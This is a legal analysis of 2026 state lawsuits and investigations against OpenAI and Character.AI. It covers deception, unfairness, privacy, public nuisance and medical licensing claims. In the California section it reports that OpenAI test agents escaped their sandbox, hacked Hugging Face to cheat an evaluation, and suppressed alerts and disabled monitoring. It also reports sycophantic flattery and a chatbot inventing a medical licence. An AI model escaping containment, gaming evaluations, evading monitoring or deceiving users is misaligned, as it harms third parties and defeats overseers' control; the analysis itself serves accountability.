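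Arizona's first count accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings. It is the strongest of the five counts because it rests on express safety claims aimed at parents, which is also why Florida's deception count is strong.

The app store ratings may be the best evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints object to the 12+ and 13+ ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. An age rating is specific, and it is mainly meant to help parents decide whether a child should have the app. Arizona can compare the store's criteria for the rating with ChatGPT's answers to a 13-year-old's account. OpenAI can reply that a rating describes an app's usual content and cannot guarantee every answer, because the software writes a new one each time. That reply would be persuasive if harmful answers were rare, but much less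 so if investigators could easily produce them.

Claims about human oversight should also be checkable. If OpenAI said that people reviewed something, its records should show who reviewed it and when.

### Is "safe" just sales talk?

OpenAI's obvious defence is that "safe" is vague praise that ordinary buyers discount, which is reasonable for some of the statements at issue. Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", followed by a footnote that reads "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. OpenAI's claim alone is weak evidence of deception because it describes an intention, and a company can have safety in mind and still build something dangerous. Most adults also understand that people can be hurt using a car or ladder that is called safe.

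The defence is much weaker when OpenAI names a safeguard, because a claim of that kind is either accurate or not. WNYC quotes the company as saying that it has a more protective experience for minors, an age prediction tool, and tools for parents, and that it puts users in the protective version when it is not confident of their age. If the age prediction tool regularly took 14-year-olds for adults, a parent who relied on that description would have been misled about something important.

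The states can also argue that OpenAI's testing does not support its general claims. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing approach, an advertiser that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers could reasonably assume that the company tested whether it is. A state could then win by showing that OpenAI skipped the tests, rushed them or ignored the results, without proving how often ChatGPT harms children. On this theory, internal test reports are more useful evidence than the distressing chat logs that fill the complaints.

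Texas goes further. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that Paxton's office treats even old, obscure or subjective statements as possible violations, whether or not any consumer saw them. If the courts accepted this, the sales talk defence would nearly disappear in Texas. But this is only the office's reading of the statute, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for an opinion that no customer read.

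The complaints also claim that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. This claim looks weaker than the safety claim because ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. The notice gives users reason to check a date or a tax rule, but it does little to warn parents that the chatbot might discuss methods of suicide with a child.

### Hidden design features

Arizona's second count is deception by omission. The state says OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into behaving in ways they did not choose. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made people dependent on ChatGPT through two such patterns, the chatbot's human-like manner and its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree.

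Sycophancy is a better example of something hidden than the human-like manner, which anyone who uses ChatGPT can see. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant has no easy way to know that many other users get the same praise. The omission also seems material, since people would probably trust the advice less if they knew.

OpenAI publicly admitted the sycophancy problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too flattering. The admission helps Arizona prove that the company knew about the problem, but makes it harder to argue that the company concealed it afterwards. For omissions, unlike false statements, Arizona's statute also requires the state to show that OpenAI intended people to rely on the concealment. Internal documents about keeping users engaged could prove that intent, so the omission count depends heavily on what the state finds in OpenAI's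 files.

### Inadequate age checks and testing

In the third count, Arizona alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by offering a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age verification or testing. Arizona has to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. OpenAI's advertising is irrelevant to this count.

Deaths and self-harm are clearly substantial injuries, but the state must connect them to ChatGPT. A young teenager cannot be expected to recognise and avoid the risk. OpenAI will say parents could have used its controls, but those controls do little for a parent who does not know their child has an account.

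The parties will probably disagree most about the benefits. OpenAI will want the court to consider everything ChatGPT does for its users. Arizona should answer that the relevant practice is offering the chatbot without a reliable age check, so only the benefits of having no check should count. Those benefits are real but much smaller, since they amount to adults not having to hand over identity documents and people without them still being able to use the service. The same argument applies to testing, where the benefit of a shorter test is that people get the new model sooner. That is hard to weigh against a serious injury that a longer test would have prevented.

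This makes the age-check half of the count fairly strong. The testing half is harder to prove because Arizona must show what more testing would have found. If OpenAI cut a test short but the missing weeks would have revealed nothing, the shorter test did not cause the injury.

### Unlicensed advice

In the fourth count, Arizona argues that it is unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". States have separate laws against unlicensed practice, but under the unfairness test a missing licence matters less than the injury.

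Some of the alleged injuries are severe. Texas cites the death of a teenager, Sam Nelson, whose parents say that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. Other alleged injuries are financial, such as those from bad tax advice.

This is probably the weakest unfairness claim, though, if it challenges all professional advice from ChatGPT. Many people use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer or see a doctor soon, and accurate free advice benefits them greatly. The standing notice about mistakes also gives adults some way to avoid harm. Arizona would do better to identify a particular failure, such as approving dangerous combinations of drugs, which OpenAI could fix without making ChatGPT refuse every medical question.

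### Unsecured test environments

The last count concerns sandboxes, the isolated computer systems in which developers test their models. Arizona says that OpenAI failed to secure the sandboxes, that its models escaped and hacked outsiders, and that the company hid the incidents from consumers.

The alleged omission is an awkward fit for deception law. The state has to show that it was likely to affect what people bought or did, and someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI runs its security tests. The state's case is stronger if OpenAI told customers that it tested models securely, because silence about an escape would make that statement misleading. But the complaints cite the company's own admissions about Hugging Face, so Arizona will have to be precise about what OpenAI hid and for how long.

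Breaking into someone's servers is plainly harmful, but it may not meet the federal test for unfairness, which concerns injury to consumers, because the main victims were other organisations. Iowa has brought a separate count over agent testing, and California chose a public nuisance claim for the same subject.

Arizona's stronger counts do not support the most ambitious orders the states want. A court that finds a safety claim false would normally order OpenAI to stop making the claim or to correct it, and might add a penalty. To limit the testing of advanced models, the states need the counts about testing and sandboxes, which are harder to prove.

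### What privacy laws add

Arkansas and Montana have privacy laws that avoid some of these difficulties. The Arkansas Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act took effect on 1 July 2026. Stan reports that Arkansas accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Arkansas also objects in its complaint to the use of minors' data for targeted advertising.

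Arkansas can win on these claims without showing that OpenAI deceived anyone. The law also covers teenagers up to 16, while COPPA covers only children under 13. OpenAI's terms set 13 as the minimum age, so the company can deny knowing that an 11-year-old had an account, but it openly offers ChatGPT to 14-year-olds. The law had been in force for less than four months when Arkansas sued, which limits how many violations the state can allege.

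Montana uses its general consumer privacy law, alleging that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise location data without consent. The law also requires a company to get consent from a minor, or from a parent if the minor is a child, to use design features that significantly increase or extend the minor's use of a service. This rule lets Montana address dependency directly, without proving concealment or substantial injury, whereas Arizona has to describe it as a hidden dark pattern.

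OpenAI may argue that a flattering tone is a quality of the model's answers rather than a design feature. Montana must also show that the tone kept minors on the service significantly longer. OpenAI may well have data on this, because technology companies routinely compare how long people use different versions of a product.

An order to delete data could also cover models trained on that data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a COPPA case with the federal government by agreeing to destroy both the children's data it had improperly collected and the algorithms it had built with that data. A state court that ordered the same of OpenAI would have to decide what to do about a model trained on minors' conversations along with a vast amount of other text. Retraining such a model could be extremely expensive.

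Texas's second count looks less secure. The state brought it under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which requires certain services to register users' ages and give parents tools. Bot Mutiny quotes the state's allegation that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". But the act applies only to services that, among other conditions, let users interact socially with each other, and ChatGPT mainly connects a user with a model. Texas could point to features for sharing conversations, and a court would have to decide whether those meet the condition.

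The weakness matters because Texas has fewer other legal grounds than Arizona. The part of its consumer law that the attorney general enforces covers false, misleading or deceptive practices and does not mention unfair ones. If the SCOPE Act claim fails, Texas will have to present even a missing age check as deception.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competing products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails. It has also told these states, as it told Florida, that it wants rules for the whole industry.

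The August launch could weaken the states' case. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states answer that the current version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. A state can still seek penalties for what OpenAI did before August, but a judge deciding on an injunction will want to know whether the danger continues.

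OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some political force in Texas. Paxton was the Republican nominee for the US Senate when he sued, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was funding Paxton's campaign. But a political motive is not normally a defence to a consumer protection claim. Of the attorneys general in the other eight states, only Arizona's is a Democrat, and Arizona's claims broadly match those of its Republican partners.

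All nine cases were still at the complaint stage in late October, and no court had ruled on the claims. OpenAI will probably first try to remove the cases to federal court, as it did in Florida, or ask the state judges to dismiss them.

### The federal demands for documents

On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission also reportedly sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Zweifel-Keegan, citing Axios, says each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards.

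These demands do not limit the states. An investigation creates no law that could preempt state law, and federal and state bans on deceptive practices have coexisted for decades. Even a federal lawsuit would have a narrow effect. While the commission has a case pending against a defendant for violating the federal children's privacy rule, COPPA bars states from suing that defendant under the same rule, but the nine states are suing under their own laws.

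A federal settlement could matter more. If OpenAI agreed with the commission on a particular age-check system, it could argue that it could not comply with both the settlement and a state order requiring a different system. It could also cite the settlement as evidence that its conduct was now reasonable. Refunds to consumers under a federal settlement would probably reduce what the states could recover for the same people.

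For now, the federal inquiry is more likely to help the states than to hinder them. The commission can share documents it obtains with state attorneys general who agree to keep them confidential. The states can also seek civil penalties for a first violation of their general consumer laws, which the commission usually cannot do under its own statute. Anthropic is being questioned in the federal inquiry but is not a defendant in any of the nine suits. If the documents showed that its safety claims went beyond what its testing supported, an attorney general could bring much the same deception count against it.

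## California's public nuisance suit over OpenAI's internal testing

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests models internally before selling them. The earlier state suits mostly concern what ChatGPT told its users. The eight states that sued in October also complained about OpenAI's test environments, but mainly to supplement their claims about the chatbot. California's suit is entirely about the testing and what OpenAI said about it.

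Targeting OpenAI's internal testing spares Bonta several problems that other states face. He doesn't have to prove that a chatbot is a "product", or that ChatGPT caused a user to kill. Section 230 and the First Amendment may protect some of a chatbot's answers, but they are little help to a company whose software broke into someone else's servers. OpenAI also has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a California judge who ordered changes to its testing would be dealing with a local business. California's difficulty is showing that badly contained research is itself illegal.

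Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose charitable duties his office also oversees. Unlike Florida and Texas, California did not name Sam Altman as a defendant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time. The attack was aimed at getting information that would help the agents cheat on the evaluation, and it succeeded, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents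 escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports roughly 700 attacking agents and 17,600 separate actions.

OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That admission may be the most damaging fact in the case. California alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

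OpenAI has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without the details, because Bonta described the incidents as involving "access to third-party networks and websites", which could mean anything from opening a public page against instructions to stealing medical records. The complaint mentions a few that sound serious, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases that hold health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

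### The demands for documents

State investigators were already questioning OpenAI before the attack. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on matters such as advertising and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, so it mainly concerned the product OpenAI sells.

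In the first joint response to the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 others sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August. They told it to preserve 11 categories of records, covering the attack, any earlier intrusions and any internal warnings about testing. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter did not compel OpenAI to hand over anything or stop any test, but it put the company on notice that destroying records could lead to court sanctions. Eight of the 15 states that signed it have now sued OpenAI, including Florida, which had sued before the attack.

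Alabama, another signatory, later issued a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena contains 16 requests and set a deadline of 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. One request is for the name of every employee who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit.

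Those employees could be excellent witnesses. But less than three weeks earlier, Alabama had joined a letter telling OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and some staff may keep quiet if raising a concern puts their name on a list for the state. OpenAI could also object that the request is too broad. Limiting it to people who had warned about the Hugging Face evaluation or similar tests would probably still identify most of the useful witnesses.

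Bonta's office announced its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, Headwaters Wire reports. He sued 47 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI had responded to the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to share information.

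Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI provided summaries but withheld the underlying records. If Bonta asked a court to enforce his subpoena, he would have to meet a low standard under the leading case, *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The state must have authority to investigate the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the records must be reasonably relevant. Records of agents escaping from tests would seem to meet this standard easily.

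OpenAI might have good reasons to withhold some records. Its lawyers' advice is privileged, and detailed logs could help other people repeat an attack. A judge could address that risk by restricting who sees the logs, so the risk doesn't justify withholding a basic account of each incident.

Filing suit gave Bonta a litigant's ordinary right to demand evidence and question witnesses under oath. He will need that right because the refusal to answer does not prove that the testing was illegal, and the 80 incidents will be much more useful to the state once it knows what happened in them.

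### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the California Business and Professions Code), the state's main UDAP law. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a practice that is any one of the three violates the law.

The words "business act or practice" are broader than the "trade or commerce" that Florida's law covers. Testing a model is part of how OpenAI conducts its business even if no customer ever uses that model. California therefore has a good answer to the argument that internal research falls outside consumer protection law.

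Under the *unlawful* branch of the Unfair Competition Law, the state can generally treat a business practice that violates another statute as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law too, and seek the remedies that law provides. California's computer crime statute, which makes hacking a crime, is an obvious candidate, but its main offences require a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. Whether a court would attribute an AI agent's "knowledge" to its developer is an open question. A public nuisance is also unlawful, so proving the nuisance claim would probably prove this branch as well. The cover of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

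The *unfair* branch has no settled definition in consumer cases. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether the practice goes against a policy found in a particular law, and some apply the federal unfairness test. The first approach suits Bonta best because it is not limited to consumer injuries.

If the judge does weigh harm against usefulness, OpenAI will argue that its tests protect the public by revealing what a model can do before release. This argument has considerable merit. Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards because they cannot measure how well it can hack if it refuses to try. California complains that OpenAI removes these protections during experiments, but an order to keep them on could make some safety tests pointless. The state has a stronger argument about containment, because OpenAI would get the same information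 from a test in a secure environment. The judge should therefore weigh the harm from an escape against the cost of better isolation and monitoring.

The *fraudulent* branch looks strongest. Despite the name, it requires no proof of intent or reliance, only that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. California says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and research environments secure enough to keep models from doing damage outside them. A promise of constant oversight would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI learning of a two-day attack from the victim.

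OpenAI can reply that one failure does not make an earlier description of its safeguards false, and much will depend on the description's exact wording. The evidence of earlier missed signs matters because it bears on whether the monitoring ever worked as OpenAI described. California can also explain better than Arizona can why customers would care about test environments. Many businesses connect OpenAI's agents to their own systems, so they have an obvious interest in whether the company can control those agents.

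### What the claim is worth

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta wants that amount from each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants at most $400,000 combined. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted, the maximum would be $88 million, which is still manageable for a company of OpenAI's size.

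The deception theory could produce a much larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with each communication counted as a violation. OpenAI's safety statements reached a very large audience, but a judge would have to decide whether publishing one web page is one violation or many. The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

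Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California courts once sharply limited this remedy, called disgorgement, under this law, but a 2023 statute made it available to the attorney general. The amount would be difficult to work out because an insecure test earns nothing by itself. The state would have to estimate how much OpenAI saved by spending less on containment, or how much sooner it could sell a model.

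A judge will decide these issues without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury trial when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under this law. Having a judge decide probably suits a case that will depend heavily on technical evidence.

### The elements of a public nuisance

The second claim, public nuisance, is older and less predictable. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. Typical examples are a factory that pollutes a town's air and a business that blocks a public road.

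Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is "injurious to health" or that obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time, even if it does not affect them all equally. Section 3494 allows an authorised public body or officer to abate a public nuisance.

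The courts have added requirements. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court explained that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it causes significant harm, and unreasonable if that harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the interference.

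Causation should be the easy part for Bonta to prove, because OpenAI ran the tests on its own models in an environment it designed. Harm to property is also plausible, since an intruder on a company's servers interferes with the company's use of them.

It is harder to show that enough people are affected. In July, the agents' main target was a single company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers "any computer or network connected to the internet", and that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from its experiments. But they already pay to protect themselves from human hackers, and would still do so if OpenAI closed. The state therefore needs evidence that OpenAI's tests noticeably increase the danger or the cost. Evidence that the 80 incidents affected many different organisations would help.

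### Lead paint and opioids

In recent decades, governments have sued entire industries for public nuisance, with mixed results. The best precedent for Bonta is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, and a trial judge ordered three of them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove the hazard. The appeals court upheld liability for houses built before 1951 and told the trial court to recalculate the sum. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, about 19 years after the litigation began.

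The companies in *ConAgra* no longer controlled the lead paint, which was on the walls of private homes. The court still held them responsible because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. It also treated the safety of housing across a community as a public concern. The ruling that lead paint inside private homes can be a public nuisance makes it hard to argue that intrusions into private computer networks never qualify.

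*ConAgra* also requires knowledge of the hazard. OpenAI knew that its models could be dangerous, since California says the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but it may not have known that this test environment was insecure. The August letter from Iowa and its partners cites press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests of the models. If the right people at OpenAI saw those warnings, the state's evidence of knowledge would be strong. Bonta can also argue that he doesn't need to prove as much, because OpenAI created the danger directly, while the paint companies promoted a product that others applied.

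Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It threw out a $465 million judgment over the company's marketing of opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of lawful products. The court reasoned that selling a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer loses control of the product after the sale, and that nuisance law could make the manufacturer liable forever. It also warned against letting judges use the doctrine to manage complicated social problems.

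Much of this reasoning does not apply to OpenAI's tests. The company had not sold the experimental models, and it could have shut down the computers running them. In that respect, the case is closer to the factory that pollutes the air than to the opioid litigation. The Oklahoma court's objections apply much more strongly to Florida's nuisance count, which concerns a product that OpenAI released to millions of people.

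Two of those objections still matter in California. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers looks like a private right, and many private rights don't necessarily add up to a public one. A judge may also be wary of writing safety rules for AI research under a doctrine that offers almost no guidance on what they should be. Bonta is helped by the fact that *ConAgra* carries authority in California's trial courts and the Oklahoma decision doesn't. But in 2021, after a long trial, an Orange County judge rejected public nuisance claims that several California counties and the city of Oakland had brought against opioid manufacturers.

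### Is a future attack a nuisance now?

The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, and an abatement order cannot undo it. To get such an order, California has to identify something that still needs abating.

OpenAI can cite cases about groundless or premature fears. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), owners of property near an airport sued over jet fuel tanks they feared would explode. The appeals court held that they could not base a private nuisance claim solely on the fear of a future injury. If OpenAI has repaired its test environments, it could similarly argue that the state's claim rests solely on the fear of a hacking attack that has not happened.

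Bonta's best reply is that the nuisance is the present practice of running dangerous tests in insecure conditions, and that the next attack would only be its consequence. Courts have long drawn similar distinctions. In *People v. Sands* (1806), a New York court held that keeping gunpowder near houses was not automatically a public nuisance, but that keeping it carelessly could be. *ConAgra* also supports this argument, because the court described abatement as a remedy against future harm. The companies had to pay to make houses safe even if no child living there had yet been poisoned.

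The record is also worse for OpenAI than it was for the owners of the fuel tanks, which had not exploded, because OpenAI's agents have escaped repeatedly. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The training pause that the company announced on 25 September ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue in California or Florida that the pause makes a court order unnecessary.

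The nuisance claim probably depends on what OpenAI has fixed. If it still runs similar tests with similar weaknesses, a judge could reasonably find a present interference with public safety. If OpenAI can show that it now contains the tests properly, the claim would be mostly about past conduct. The Unfair Competition Law would then be more useful, because it allows penalties for completed violations and lets a court enjoin anyone who "has engaged" in a banned practice. Courts usually want some sign that the practice could happen again before they issue an injunction.

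### What an order could require

Abatement can mean an order to remove the hazard or to pay for its removal. A repair fund made sense for lead paint because inspectors could find the houses and estimate the cost, but it makes little sense for a threat to every computer on the internet, because such a threat has no natural limit.

An order aimed at OpenAI's own practices would be more sensible. A judge could require the company to isolate the computers it uses for dangerous tests, watch the agents continuously, and report any escape to the state within a fixed time. These terms follow directly from the alleged wrong, insecure testing, whereas Florida's attempt to stop new models doesn't follow directly from its claims about a chatbot.

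The judge could take some of the order's details from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. The framework calls for continuous and robust monitoring, which California alleges OpenAI failed to provide. Ordering a company to keep its own promise is easier to defend than inventing a standard. But the order should specify the required monitoring, because OpenAI could otherwise weaken its obligations by rewriting the policy. Other developers might also respond to such an order by promising less in their own policies.

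### OpenAI's response and the next steps

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Since July, he said, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

Neither point is a full defence, because a practice can be unfair or a nuisance even if the whole industry follows it, and improvements made after an attack do not excuse the conduct before it. But both points could affect the remedy. If no lab can reliably contain its most capable agents, the judge will struggle to say what reasonable containment would have been. Bonta could answer that a company should not run a test it cannot contain, but he would then be close to asking for the kind of halt that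 Florida wants.

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a private suit against five AI companies, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The suit relies on that law alone and seeks only an injunction, whereas Bonta is suing one company and also wants penalties and profits.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's first substantive filing may not come until mid-December or later. OpenAI could try to move the case to federal court, but that strategy failed in Florida, and Bonta has sued only under state law. A more promising option is a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a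 claim because the alleged facts, even if true, would not be illegal. The nuisance claim is the more likely target, since the claim under the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law needs no new legal theory.

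## Character.AI: professional licensing and bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liability from lawsuits. Users of its app talk to AI characters, including supposed doctors and therapists, many of which other users created. The company is much smaller than a frontier developer such as OpenAI, which has the money to fight eleven state lawsuits at once. But its troubles raise two questions that could matter for a frontier developer too: whether a chatbot can break the laws that license doctors and therapists, and what a state can still do to a company that has run out of money.

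### The state investigations

Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful death suit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The suit alleged that a character drew a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent, sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The investigators found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In August 2025, Texas also began examining whether the company had misleadingly marketed its chatbots as mental health tools.

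Later in 2025, according to the Connecticut Attorney General, attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and 12 other AI companies demanding safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter had no legal force. Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters that year, and in early 2026 it settled several private lawsuits over self-harm and suicide.

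Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, relying mainly on consumer protection law. No other attorney general had sued by the time of the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky's complaint cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Other states tried to negotiate safety terms but could not reach agreement. Neither Kentucky's case nor a separate one in Pennsylvania appears to have reached a final judgment before the bankruptcy.

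### A chatbot with a medical licence number

On 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State invoked the state's medical licensing law in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which asked a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully.

The case rests on one conversation between a state investigator in Harrisburg and a character called Emilie. The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted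 with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Each state defines the practice of medicine in its own statute, usually broadly enough to cover diagnosing or treating an illness. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bans anyone without a licence from practising medicine or posing as someone authorised to practise it. The ban on posing suits this case well, because the state doesn't have to show that Emilie's advice was bad or that a chatbot can diagnose depression.

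An injunction against unlicensed practice is also unusually easy to get. The state's medical board can seek one without showing that anyone was injured, whereas attorneys general suing over unfair practices have to prove actual or likely harm. But the injunction does not compensate patients. Unlicensed practice is often also a crime. In California, it can lead to a $10,000 fine and a year in jail.

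Several bodies enforce licensing laws. Doctors, psychologists and counsellors usually have separate state boards, which investigate complaints themselves or through a larger agency. In Pennsylvania that agency answers to the governor, so the state could sue without its elected attorney general. For lawyers, the state's highest court usually makes the final decision on what counts as practising law, and bar committees or the attorney general bring the cases.

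Character Technologies' natural defence is that Emilie is fictional. An actor who plays a doctor does not practise medicine, and the app warns users that its characters are not real people. This defence is reasonable for a story set in a hospital, but much weaker here, because someone who asks for a licence number is trying to find out whether the doctor is real, and Emilie gave a false one.

The company could also invoke Section 230, since users write many of the characters' descriptions. That might protect it from liability for the words "Doctor of psychiatry", but its own model produced the licence number. A harder problem for Pennsylvania is that the act applies to a "person", which software is not. The state therefore argues that the company itself practises medicine by allowing the character to pose as a doctor, and courts have little experience with that argument. The First Amendment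 could also be an obstacle, though the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Chatbots on other platforms have behaved like Emilie. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters tested on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. A frontier developer whose model will play any role a user requests could have the same problem.

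A character that calls itself a psychologist would raise the same issues under a different statute. States generally reserve the title "psychologist" for licence holders, so the claim alone may be enough for a case. Some states let anyone use the title "therapist," so if a character there called itself only a therapist, the board would probably have to show that the character assessed or treated a mental disorder.

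### Medical advice without a false licence

ChatGPT does not normally claim to be a doctor, so to use licensing law against its ordinary medical answers, a state would have to argue that giving the advice is itself practicing medicine.

Professional licensing statutes are broad enough that they could plausibly apply to chatbots. California's covers anyone who diagnoses or treats an ailment without a licence. Read literally, that could include a chatbot that tells a user his rash is shingles, but it could also include a relative who tells him the same thing, so courts need some way to limit the statute.

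Cases about legal advice suggest a limit. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because the author was not advising any particular reader. Courts have been less lenient with software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the program Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to practising law. The state legislature quickly changed the statute to permit such programs if they carried a clear disclaimer. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the seller of a web program that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law, partly because the program chose which legal exemptions to claim for each customer.

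A chatbot that discusses one person's symptoms is more like the bankruptcy program than the book. Still, a licensing case against a general model would be difficult. The developer would argue that its answers are speech, that it tells users to see a doctor, and that millions of people benefit from the information. These arguments are also the main problem with Arizona's unlicensed advice count against OpenAI. Pennsylvania built its case around a false licence, which suggests that its lawyers wanted to avoid them.

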